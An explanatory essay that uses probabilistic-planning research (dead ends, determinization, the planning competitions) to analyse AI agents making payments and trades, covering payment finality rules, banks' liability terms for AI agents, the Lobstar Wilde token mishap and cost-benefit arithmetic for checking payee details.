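# When AI Agents Can Plan Payments and Trades Around the Most Likely Outcome

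## What makes a planning problem probabilistically interesting?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. Given a starting situation, a list of available actions and a goal, a program called a planner looks for a way to reach the goal. In classical planning every action has one known result, but in probabilistic planning an action can have more than one possible result. For example, a robot may drop the cup it tries to lift, a car may get a flat tyre, and a payment may reach the wrong account.

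Weighing every possible result of every action takes a lot of computation, so many planners assume that each action will have its most probable result and make a new plan if something else happens. This works about as well as any other method on many problems. Researchers call a problem *probabilistically interesting* when a planner that ignores the probabilities makes worse decisions than one that weighs them.

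People have begun to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, pay bills, buy goods and place trades. Planning around the most likely outcome may be adequate for some of these tasks and ruinous for others. No published study appears to sort financial tasks this way. Planning researchers developed their tests for this distinction on toy problems with blocks, cars and ladders, where anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

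### States, actions and dead ends

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) introduced *climber*, one of the smallest problems that show the difference. A 2018 blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, retells the story. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen down. If the person calls for help, people nearby will certainly put the ladder back up. The person can also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

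A *state* describes the situation in as much detail as the problem needs. This example needs four states: on the roof with the ladder down (the initial state), on the roof with the ladder up, safe on the ground (the goal), and dead. An *action* moves the person from one state to another. Calling for help and going down the ladder each have one possible outcome. Climbing down unaided has two, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

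The standard mathematical form for such a problem is a Markov decision process, in which P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached *s*. *Replanning with Guarantees for Planning under Uncertainty* (Schmalz, 2021) describes a common variant, the stochastic shortest path problem, in which each action has a positive cost and the aim is to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost. If every action in *climber* costs 1, getting help costs 2 (call, then descend) and the unaided climb costs 1.

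When outcomes are certain, the solution is a *plan*, a fixed sequence of actions. When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence is not enough, because the second action may make no sense after an unexpected result of the first. The solution is then a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each state the agent may be in. One policy can produce many different histories. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes along it, and the policy's *goal probability* is the sum of the probabilities of all histories that end in a goal state. In *climber*, the policy of climbing has a goal probability of 0.6, and the policy of calling for help has a goal probability of 1.

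A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. In this story, death is a dead end. Schmalz's definition also covers states where the agent can keep acting forever, perhaps in circles, with no chance of reaching the goal. Whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal. Being on the roof without a ladder would not be a dead end for someone who wanted to stay there.

### Three ways to take chance out of a problem

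Classical planners are very fast, and researchers wanted that speed for problems that involve chance. The usual method is *determinization*, which turns a problem with chance outcomes into one without them so that a classical planner can solve it. The best-known example is FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). It determinizes the problem once, passes it to a classical planner called FF, and follows the resulting plan until it reaches a state the plan did not cover. It then calls FF again from that state, a step called *replanning*. How well this works depends heavily on how the determinization treats the chance outcomes.

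The program keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. In *climber*, the unaided climb ends safely on the ground with probability 0.6 and in a fatal fall with probability 0.4, so the program treats it as always safe. FF then picks the climb because it takes one action and the alternative takes two. Replanning can't help, because the only unexpected outcome is the climber's death.

This determinization can also make a solvable problem look impossible. Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning*, point out that it can delete every path to the goal. Suppose an action works one time in twenty and otherwise does nothing. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the action as doing nothing and never uses it, although an agent that kept trying would succeed.

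**The planner can treat every outcome as a separate action.** The unaided climb splits into two actions, "climb and arrive" and "climb and fall", and the planner may choose between them as if each were certain. This preserves every path to the goal. Yoon and his co-authors note that it also gives a modest guarantee that the program takes an action only if that action begins some sequence with a non-zero chance of success. But the planner ignores probabilities, so it rates a one-in-a-thousand outcome as highly as a certain one. In *climber* it selects "climb and arrive", again because that plan takes one action instead of two.

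**Do the same, and charge for unlikely outcomes.** Each outcome again becomes a separate action, but its cost is now the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p. The logarithm is there because probabilities along a path multiply, while a classical planner adds up costs. Since

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ = −ln (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ),

the cheapest path is also the most probable one. A certain outcome costs nothing. "Climb and arrive" costs −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, while calling for help and going down the ladder cost 0 each. The planner waits for help. According to *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, this is the only one of the three determinizations that solves *climber*.

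The choice of cost formula affects which plan the planner chooses. In their own experiments, Hertle and colleagues use 1/p as the cost of an outcome with probability p. This suits an action that the agent can repeat, because 1/p is the average number of attempts needed if a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. In *climber*, the climb then costs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the route with help costs 2, so the planner chooses the climb. But the formula assumes that the agent can try again after a failure, and here a failed climb leaves the climber with a broken neck.

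Logarithmic costs have a weakness too, though a less obvious one. Minimizing them finds the most probable single history, but the agent wants the policy most likely to reach the goal, and that probability may be a sum over many histories. Two problems from the 2004 planning competition show when these aims agree and when they differ. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) gives the numbers for both.

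Towers of Hanoise is the puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, except that the player may drop a disk and lose it for good. The player can move one disk at a time or two. Before the biggest disk has moved, a single move succeeds with probability 0.99 and a double move with 0.80; afterwards the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90. Moving the four smaller disks takes fifteen single moves or three double moves. The best policy uses single moves up to and including the biggest disk and double moves after that, and it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁶ × 0.9³, or about 0.62. Using only single moves gives 0.39, and using double moves for everything except the biggest disk gives 0.37. Minimizing logarithmic costs selects the best policy. In the first half, the costs total 0.15 for the fifteen single moves and 0.67 for the three double moves; in the second half, they total 0.77 and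 0.32. Every failure here is fatal, so each policy has only one history that ends in success, and the probability of that history is the goal probability.

In Tireworld, a car drives along a network of roads and has a 15% chance of a flat tyre on each stretch. It can carry one spare, which it can pick up only in certain places, and a flat without a spare is a dead end. The shortest route takes nine stretches and succeeds with probability 0.85⁹, about 0.23. A longer route that passes the spares succeeds with probability 0.57. A planner with logarithmic costs still takes the shortest route. Every successful history includes at least nine stretches, each with a factor of at most 0.85, so no single history is more probable than driving the shortest route without a flat. The spare helps only in histories where a tyre goes flat and the driver changes it. Each of these histories is unlikely, but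 there are so many of them that the longer route is worth taking.

So using the logarithm protects an agent against outcomes that are bad and final. Neither this method nor the two cruder ones accounts for the value of preparing to survive a setback.

### What the competitions showed

The first international competition for probabilistic planners took place in 2004. Ten planners from seven research groups tackled twenty previously unseen problems. The organisers ran a server that simulated the world. A planner sent an action, and the server drew an outcome at random and sent back the new state. Each planner had fifteen minutes per problem to make up to thirty attempts.

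Most of the entries weighed probabilities, but FF-Replan, which at that time kept only the most likely outcome of each action, beat them all. Younes and colleagues attribute the victory largely to the choice of problems. Fourteen of the twenty came from two families, Blocksworld and Boxworld. In Blocksworld the planner stacks blocks, and a block slips onto the table a quarter of the time. In Boxworld it delivers parcels by truck and plane, and one truck journey in five ends in the wrong city. Both mishaps only cause delays, and the intended result is always the most likely one, so ignoring the mishaps makes planning much faster and loses very little. FF-Replan completed all thirty attempts at the largest Blocksworld problem, which had 21 blocks, while the general-purpose planners that weighed probabilities completed none.

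The organisers had also written several problems to defeat this kind of planner. Exploding Blocksworld is the clearest case. Each block carries a charge that goes off with probability 0.3 when the planner puts the block down, and the blast destroys whatever is underneath. The usual way to solve a Blocksworld problem is to spread the blocks on the table and build up from there. With seven live blocks, that method destroys the table 92% of the time. A careful planner first sets off the charges on blocks it does not need. On the competition problem it still has to risk two explosions, so the best possible success rate is 0.7², or 49%.

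The table gives results on four of these harder problems. Some come from Younes and colleagues, and the rest come from Yoon and colleagues, who later ran an all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the same problems.

| 2004 problem | Best possible success rate | FF-Replan, most likely outcome only | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 49% | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
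| Tireworld (no breakdown service) | 57% | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 62% | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Zeno Travel | 100% | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

(The Tireworld row leaves out one planner that scored 30 of 30 because of a server bug, which let it carry out actions that the rules forbade.)

Some of these scores closely match the theory. Seven successes in thirty is 23%, the expected rate for taking the direct road in Tireworld. Eleven in thirty is 37%, the expected rate for always moving two disks at once in Hanoise. The score of zero in Hanoise is harder to explain, since either careless strategy should succeed more than a third of the time.

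Zeno Travel has no dead ends. Passengers board and leave a plane, and the action that completes boarding succeeds one time in twenty. The winning version of FF-Replan removed the successful outcome, which left a problem with no solution. The all-outcomes version kept it, retried the action until it worked, and reached the goal every time.

On Exploding Blocksworld, however, the entrants that reasoned explicitly about probabilities did worse than the one that ignored them. A planner gains nothing from considering probabilities if it can't finish the calculation in the time allowed, and this is still the best argument for ignoring them.

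A planner called FPG won a second competition in 2006. It succeeded in 54% of 4,050 attempts across nine families of problems, according to *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006). FF-Replan was not an official entrant (Givan, one of the organisers, was also one of its creators), but its creators tested it on the same problems. The all-outcomes version had a higher success rate than FPG in eight of the nine families and averaged about 77%.

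The two results involve different planners, though people often cite them together as a double triumph for replanning. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. On the 2006 problems, it averaged about 41%, below the official winner, and failed every attempt in three problem families. A planner that assumed the best about every action would have won in 2006. An agent that plans around the most likely outcome resembles the 2004 version, so that version's weaker record is the relevant one for judging it.

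In the 2006 Tireworld problems, flat tyres could still strand the car, yet the all-outcomes version reached the goal in 82% of attempts and the most-likely version in 69%. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the maps required no careful choice of route. On the maps that did, the program seemed to have been lucky. The new Exploding Blocksworld problems were also easier, partly because a destroyed table no longer meant immediate failure. A dead end in a problem is therefore weak evidence that a simple planner will do badly on it.

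Yoon and colleagues suggested that future organisers try out candidate problems on a replanner like their own and keep some that it could not handle.

### Little and Thiébaux's criteria

Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux had both lost in these comparisons, Thiébaux with a team in 2004 and Little with his own planner in 2006. In a paper for ICAPS's *W6. International Planning Competition* (2007), a workshop on the competition's future, they examined which problems really need a probabilistic planner. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes their answer as three conditions, in slightly different terms from the paper's. Small changes to the roof story show what each condition rules out.

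**There is more than one route to the goal.** If there were no people in the street, the unaided climb would be the only way down. Knowing the odds could not improve the decision, however dangerous the climb, because a planner that calculated the 40% risk precisely would do the same as one that left it out.

**The agent has a real choice where the routes part.** At some state, two actions must differ in how likely they are to lead down one route or the other. Suppose instead that the ladder is swaying against the wall, and the wind decides whether it settles within reach or drops to the ground with nobody there to lift it. There are two ways down, one with the ladder and one without. The wind picks between them, though, and the person has no decision to make. (A real choice of this kind implies that there is more than one route, so the condition about routes is strictly redundant. It is still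 quicker to check.)

**The problem has a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially.** This condition matters most, and a problem can fail it in three ways.

Some planning problems have no dead ends. In ordinary Blocksworld, for example, a dropped block lands on the table, and the planner can pick it up again.

A planning problem may have dead ends that no choice affects. If a roof has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing in the next minute whatever the person under it does, that risk gives them no reason to prefer one action to another. Under these criteria, a dead end is *avoidable* if some state has two available actions, *a* and *b*, such that *a* leads to the dead end with a higher probability than *b*.

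The dead end may also be avoidable in a way that any planner would find. If the wall were so high that nobody could survive the unaided climb, climbing would be on no path to the goal, and even a planner that assumes perfect luck would call for help. The dead end is *non-trivially avoidable* only if the goal is still possible after either action. This is true in the original story, where the unaided climb succeeds 60% of the time, so a planner that ignores the other 40% has no reason to avoid it.

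Schmalz uses a stricter definition of "avoidable", under which a problem has only avoidable dead ends if some policy is certain to avoid them all. Towers of Hanoise fails that test because each move carries some risk of losing a disk. Its dead ends still count as avoidable under the criteria here, because the choice between single and double moves changes the risk. This looser definition is more useful for decisions that always carry some risk, as payments and trades usually do.

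Little and Thiébaux also built a harder test, triangle tireworld. As Hertle and colleagues describe it, the roads form a triangle with the start at one corner and the goal at another. The only route with a spare tyre at every stop is the long one through the third corner. A planner that looks for the shortest path takes the direct side and is likely to get stranded, whereas in the 2006 maps the quick road was often safe enough. *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* describes improved forms of determinization that followed the criticism, and *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) reports that a well-chosen determinization can handle triangle tireworld at any size.

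The blog post presents the three conditions as necessary and sufficient for a determinizing planner to do worse than a probabilistic one. That claim is too strong in both directions. *Climber* meets all three conditions, yet the determinization with logarithmic costs solves it. Even a planner that only counts steps can get a problem of this type right by accident. If the unaided climb is split into three actions (roof to ledge, ledge to window sill, sill to ground), calling for help takes fewer steps, so the planner chooses the safe option without considering risk. Where the conditions hold, ignoring the odds *can* make an agent fail to reach its goal. Whether it does depends on whether the simplification favors the risky action, which in practice often means whether that action is also the quick or cheap one.

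The shortcut can also do harm in problems without dead ends. Zeno Travel has none, yet the most-likely version of FF-Replan failed it in all thirty attempts. Waste is a milder and probably more common kind of harm. *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on robot planning that still uses FF-Replan as a reference point, gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table, which is on the way. FF-Replan generally sends the robot past the table to the desk and, if the cup is not there, all the way back. The robot still finds the cup, so its probability of reaching the goal is the same as if it had checked the table first. But it may travel farther, and the three conditions don't account for the effort of reaching the goal.

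## When is money sent to the wrong party a dead end?

A payment to the wrong account can put a goal out of reach, like the climber's fall, or just make it slower and more expensive to reach, like the robot's second trip for the cup. Which happens depends partly on the payment system and partly on how the user words the goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's $10,000 invoice, and the agent sends the money to a stranger. If the account held $25,000, the user is $10,000 poorer, but the agent can still pay the supplier from the remaining $15,000. If the user had instead set aside exactly $10,000 and said "pay the supplier from this balance", the same mistake leaves nothing to pay with, and the agent has reached a dead end unless some money comes back.

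Other wordings of the task matter just as much. "Pay the supplier by Friday" can fail even if the stranger's bank returns all the money the following Tuesday. "Spend no more than $10,000 in total" makes an unrecovered payment a dead end even in the account that held $25,000.

The same error, sending money to the wrong party, can have three different results. It is a dead end if the agent can no longer reach the goal. It is a detour if the money comes back in time and the user loses only some days and fees. It is a plain loss if the money does not come back but other funds are enough to finish the job.

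When the error is discovered, nobody may know which of these outcomes will follow. In lending, the *recovery rate* is the share of a bad loan that the lender gets back. Here it means the share of a misdirected payment that the payer can expect to get back from the recipient, a bank or a merchant. If the agent misdirects an amount M and the recovery rate is r, the expected loss is (1 − r) × M, plus the cost of trying to recover the money.

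The recovery rate determines the expected loss, but not whether the agent can still reach its goal. For that, the agent needs to know the chance of getting enough money back soon enough. Suppose an agent with $12,000 in its account makes the same $10,000 mistake. It has $2,000 left and needs $8,000 back to pay the invoice. If strangers always return half, the agent ends up with $7,000 and can never pay. If half of all strangers return everything and the other half return nothing, the agent can pay half the time. The recovery rate is 0.5 and the expected loss is $5,000 in both cases, but the probability of reaching the goal is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

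An irrevocable payment need not be a dead end. "Irrevocable" means that the sender can't take the money back, but someone else may still return it.

### When payments become final

The table compares six ways of paying. The first four rows describe US rules, and the rows on cards and debits apply to consumers.

| Payment | When it becomes final | Who can undo it, and by when | Who bears the loss |
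|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | When the time for disputes runs out | The card issuer, if the customer complains within 60 days of the statement | Usually the merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the customer |
| Bank debit | When the time for returns runs out | The customer's bank, if the customer reports an unauthorised debit within 60 days of the statement | The party that took the money, or the customer if the debit was authorised |
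| Wire | When the recipient's bank accepts it | The recipient's bank, if it agrees and the error is of a listed kind; no fixed deadline | The sender |
| Instant transfer (FedNow) | Within seconds | The recipient's bank, if it agrees; the request should come within 60 days | The sender |
| Escrow | When the escrow holder releases the money | The escrow holder, before release and on the terms of the contract | The payer, after release |
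| Blockchain transfer | When the network confirms it | Normally only the recipient, at any time | The sender |

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, governs wires and most business payments in the United States. All fifty states have adopted it in nearly the same form, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Under New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, whether a sender can cancel depends on whether the bank has *accepted* the order, which roughly means carrying it out or taking on the duty to pay the recipient. Before acceptance, the sender can cancel as long as the bank has a reasonable chance to act on the notice. After acceptance, a cancellation works only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows it.

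Once the recipient's own bank has accepted the order, cancelling it also requires that the order was unauthorised or that the sender made one of three mistakes: paying twice, paying someone who was not entitled to the money, or paying too much. An agent that pays the wrong party can therefore ask for a cancellation, but even a willing bank can't cancel a payment to the right party for something the user didn't want.

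The bank has no duty to agree. If it does, it can reclaim the money from the recipient to the extent that the law of mistake and restitution allows, but it may recover little if the recipient has spent the money or disappeared. By default the sender also owes the bank its expenses, including lawyers' fees, even if the attempt fails, so trying to recover a wire can leave the sender worse off than writing it off.

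Under the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, if the name and account number on a payment order belong to different people, the recipient's bank may go by the number and need not check whether they match. A customer who proves that the recipient had no right to the money can sometimes refuse to pay for the order. But the customer loses this defence, and is left with a claim against the stranger who received the money, if their own bank shows that it had warned them that payments may go by number alone. A signed notice is enough to show this.

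FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, also falls under Article 4A, through a federal regulation cited in the Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular 8* (2024). The main difference from a wire is that the money arrives within seconds, so the sender has almost no time to cancel before acceptance. The Atlanta Fed's *How Do You Say Irrevocable* (2023) notes that, as with a wire, it is still possible to ask the receiving institution to return the money.

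Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the sender's bank should request the money back within 60 calendar days of settlement, although this limit does not apply to reports of fraud. The receiving bank can agree, offer part of the money, refuse, or say that it needs to investigate. The procedures strongly recommend, but do not strictly require, that it reply by midnight on the next business day and finish any investigation within ten business days. The $12,000 example is realistic because the receiving bank can return part of the money, and a ten-day investigation would be too slow for a bill due on Friday.

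FedNow is fast, but it allows one short delay. A receiving bank with doubts about a payment can accept it without crediting the recipient, and then has until the end of the next business day to decide whether to reject it. If it does, it must return the money.

Lead Bank, which offers FedNow payments to other businesses, describes the same arrangement on RTP, a rival network run by The Clearing House. Neither network supports reversals, and both carry payments of up to $10 million. In *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account*, Visions Federal Credit Union warns customers that recovery isn't guaranteed. These rules determine who may return a payment but don't show how often payments are returned, so any recovery rate for wires or instant transfers is an estimate.

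Card payments are much easier to undo. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, the law usually limits a customer's losses from unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. The card issuer refunds the rest. It can then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and through it to the merchant, which is called a chargeback.

Credit card customers have a second protection that covers even payments they authorised. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, they can dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or if the seller did not deliver them as agreed. If an agent pays a fake shop and nothing arrives, the customer has a good chance of a refund. But if the agent orders the wrong bag from an honest shop and the bag arrives as described, the customer mostly depends on the shop's returns policy.

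In a bank debit, the payee pulls the money from the payer's account. Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, gives consumers 60 days from the statement to report a debit they did not authorise. Businesses have about two banking days under the rules of the ACH network, which carries these debits. The network also carries payments that the payer sends. If an agent sends one to the wrong account, the payer's side has five banking days to submit a reversal, which may still fail if the recipient has emptied the account.

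EU law gives the payer more help with a wrong account number. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payer generally can't withdraw an order once their bank has received it, and the bank is not liable if the payer supplied the wrong number. But the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and the recipient's bank must cooperate. If they can't recover it, the payer can ask for the information needed to bring a legal claim. The Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to arrive within ten seconds. It also requires banks to check the payee's name, and a bank that sends money to the wrong party because it skipped the check must refund the payer.

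The United Kingdom goes further, but only for fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers tricked by fraudsters into sending a Faster Payment, the country's instant transfer. Customers have 13 months to claim, and the limit is £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, though the customer's bank may deduct up to £100. In the United States, consumers who authorise a payment to a scammer can't get a refund, according to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*.

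The British scheme does not cover accidental errors. Suppose £5,000 goes to the wrong account. If a fraudster tricked the customer into sending it and the claim succeeds, the customer gets back at least 98%. If an agent miscopied a digit, the customer has to hope that the recipient's bank can help. It is unclear what happens when a fraudster deceives the agent and the customer never sees the payment.

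In escrow, a third party holds the money until the seller has met agreed conditions. A mistake can usually be fixed before the money is released, but afterwards it may be as hard to undo as a wire transfer. The dangerous step for an agent is therefore confirming delivery rather than sending the money.

Nobody runs a public blockchain the way a bank runs an account, so the sender normally has no one to ask for a reversal. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them, and a court can order a known recipient to return them. Otherwise, the sender gets the money back only if the recipient chooses to return it.

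### When the agent has the user's password

Refunds for unauthorised payments usually do not cover an agent's mistakes when the user has given the agent access to the account, because those payments do not count as unauthorised.

In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's authority has ended. Under an official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" if a relative or co-worker who was given access goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Transfers by a thief who gets the card or password from the consumer by fraud or robbery count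 as unauthorised.

These rules are older than AI agents, and they define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out an AI agent. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person with access, or it could treat the agent as a tool the consumer used to make the transfer. The consumer probably bears the loss either way.

Regulation Z has a similar effect for credit cards. According to Mondaq, a charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or *apparent* authority, which arguably includes an agent that ignored its instructions. Under Article 4A, if a customer and a bank agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

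The recovery rate depends heavily on who made the charge. If a thief charges $1,000 to a stolen credit card, the customer loses at most $50, so the recovery rate is at least 95%. If the customer's own agent makes the same charge by mistake, the $50 limit probably does not apply, and the customer has to win a dispute with the merchant to get the money back.

Several large US banks set out their policies on customers' AI agents in the autumn of 2026, soon after Meta launched an AI assistant called Muse. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) compares four of them. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab do not let outside agents log in as the customer, though they allow some read-only access to data. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk and treats every transaction by the agent as authorised. The wording is slightly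 weaker in the bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which says requests through an AI tool "may be treated" as if they came from the customer. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November.

JPMorgan's updated agreement also covers customers who ignore the ban. If they give an agent access, they authorise everything it does. In October, Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, described the consequence for customers as "a liability transfer." *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* gives 27 October 2026 as the date the agreement took effect, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027.

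The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Bank of America wants a human to approve money that leaves an account. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that PNC's December terms bar outside agents from making transactions without the bank's specific permission. American Express is an exception to the trend, and Kiplinger names it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases.

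The new terms probably change little for an agent's honest mistakes. The comment in Regulation E already makes the consumer liable when a helper does more than the consumer allowed. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) applied the same principle to people a customer appoints to use an account. It made the customer liable even for transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law says otherwise.

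TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that banks also intend to hold customers responsible when an agent is hacked. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, does not let a contract take away the rights it gives consumers. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings do not automatically override federal law. The fraud exception applies if a criminal tricks the consumer into handing over a password. It is much less clear whether the exception applies if the criminal plants instructions on a web page and the consumer's own agent follows them.

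Mondaq calls the division of liability between customers and banks largely settled, but The Paypers reports that some officials see a need for legal clarification. Until the law is clarified, a cautious agent should plan as if the bank will refund nothing.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away far more than it meant to, on a blockchain where nobody could reverse the transfer. Nik Pash, a software engineer at OpenAI, created the agent. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in its honour and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts to people who begged for money on X.

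One user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all of its LOBSTAR tokens, more than 52 million.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) blames a memory failure. The agent's session had crashed because a tool's name was longer than 200 characters, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent picked up its old habits by reading its past conversations, but its memory no longer included the gift from strangers. It bought about $300 worth of tokens for the beggar and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought and sent them all.

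Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different cause: the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) also mentions a likely decimal or interface error. This is plausible, because 52,439 tokens were worth roughly $250 to $450 at the reported prices, about the size of the intended gift. But an error of exactly 1,000 times would match the agent's whole holding only by coincidence, unless the agent had misread its balance. Pash's explanation fits a little better, and he had access to the logs.

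Reports also differ on how much the agent lost. Finance Magnates and ForkLog value the tokens at about $250,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000 and Pash at $450,000. These are all paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but the market was too thin for anyone to sell 52 million tokens quickly at that price. The recipient raised only about $40,000, between 9% and 16% of the paper value. SolanaFloor reports that he sold everything within about fifteen minutes, while Whale Alert reports that he sold only part. The price later rose, making the same number of tokens worth almost $550,000 on paper.

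There is no sign that any of the tokens came back. For the goal of keeping the LOBSTAR holding, the transfer was a dead end for practical purposes, since the agent could hardly have afforded to buy the tokens back. But the agent could still try to turn $50,000 into $1 million, because it had sent only LOBSTAR and still had its SOL. The publicity then drove up trading in the token, which earned the agent fees, and by the end of the weekend pashpashpash valued the wallet at over $300,000. An agent that sends a supplier's $10,000 to the wrong party can't expect publicity to bring in money this way.

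## Which payment errors can an agent avoid, and at what price?

If Pash's explanation is right, Lobstar Wilde could have avoided its mistake at no cost by checking its token balance before buying the gift. Other payment errors cost more to prevent, and some are beyond any agent's control.

The definitions of dead ends in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* fit payments well, though nobody seems to have applied them this way before.

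If a supplier has phoned to say that the account number on its latest invoice is a forgery, paying that account is a trivially avoidable error, because the money can't reach the supplier. The bank details a new supplier emails are usually right, but the agent can confirm them before it pays, so paying the wrong account is a non-trivially avoidable error. The risk of missing a deadline is unavoidable if the invoice is due today, the only payment network the agent can use is down, and nobody knows whether it will be back by midnight.

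An error can move from one group to another when the agent's knowledge or tools change. The forged invoice is trivially avoidable only for an agent that has heard about the forgery. A mistake in the new supplier's details is an unavoidable risk for an agent that must pay today and cannot confirm them.

### A $15 check on a $10,000 payment

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. An agent has to pay $10,000 to a new supplier. One such payment in a hundred goes to the wrong account, and on average 20% of the misdirected money comes back. For $15 the agent can check the account details first, which cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.05%. The expected losses are:

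- without the check, 0.01 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $80
- with the check, $15 + 0.0005 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $19

So the check saves $61 on average. More generally, a check that costs *c* and lowers the error rate from *p* to *q* is worth buying for a payment of size *M* with recovery rate *r* if

(p − q) × (1 − r) × M > c.

With these numbers, the check pays for itself above $15 / (0.0095 × 0.8), or about $1,974.

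A check on a $10,000 payment breaks even if it stops just 19% of errors, so it can be much less effective than the example assumes. The error rate without the check matters more. If only one payment in a thousand goes astray, the expected loss on that payment is $8, and no $15 check can be worth it. That is why it makes sense to check new payees and changed details but not the hundredth payment to a familiar account. The recovery rate matters too. If 95% of the money came back, as it can when a thief uses a credit card, the break-even payment would rise to about $31,600.

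If the account doesn't have enough money to pay twice and the first payment isn't returned in time, the error is also a dead end. The check then raises the probability of reaching the goal from 99% to 99.95%. The problem therefore meets all three conditions for being probabilistically interesting.

Most-likely-outcome planning never buys the check. An unchecked payment arrives 99% of the time, so the planner treats arrival as certain and the $15 check as a waste. It would also skip the check on a $10 million payment, or if the error rate were 49%. Treating every outcome as a separate action gives the same result, because the planner can choose "pay and arrive" without the check.

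Experience may not correct this. Skipping the check leaves the agent $15 better off 99 times out of 100, and a hundred unchecked payments have a 37% chance of all arriving. Over a thousand payments, though, the agent can expect to lose about $80,000 if it checks none, compared with $19,000 if it checks them all.

With logarithmic costs, the planner assigns an unchecked payment a cost of −ln 0.99, or 0.01005, and a checked one a cost of −ln 0.9995, or 0.0005. It therefore always checks, even when that means spending $15 to check a $5 payment and avoid an expected loss of about four cents. It would also check if the check cost $1,000, because neither the price of the check nor the size of the payment enters the calculation. Jiménez, Coles and Smith, in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*, tested a planner of this type on the 2006 competition problems and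 left combining risk with other costs, such as fuel, to future work.

Multiplying the logarithmic cost by the $8,000 that would not be recovered, then adding the price of any check, fixes the problem in this example. The unchecked payment then costs $80.40 and the checked one $19.00. These are almost exactly the expected losses, because −ln(1 − p) is very close to p when p is small.

But the repair works only if the model treats "check and pay" as a single action that succeeds 99.95% of the time. A more detailed model separates the outcomes of the check. In 99.05% of cases the check finds nothing wrong and the agent pays. In the other 0.95% it finds an error, and the agent gets the right details before paying. In this model, the details were right all along in the most probable history. That history has a probability of 0.99 with or without the check, so the logarithmic costs are equal, and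 once the planner also counts the $15 it skips the check. The planner ignores the spare tyres in Tireworld for the same reason. Whether a planner with logarithmic costs always checks or never does can therefore depend on how a programmer described the action.

### Name checks, call-backs and test payments

The example depends most on the share of misdirected payments that a check stops, and nobody seems to have published that figure for any of the usual checks.

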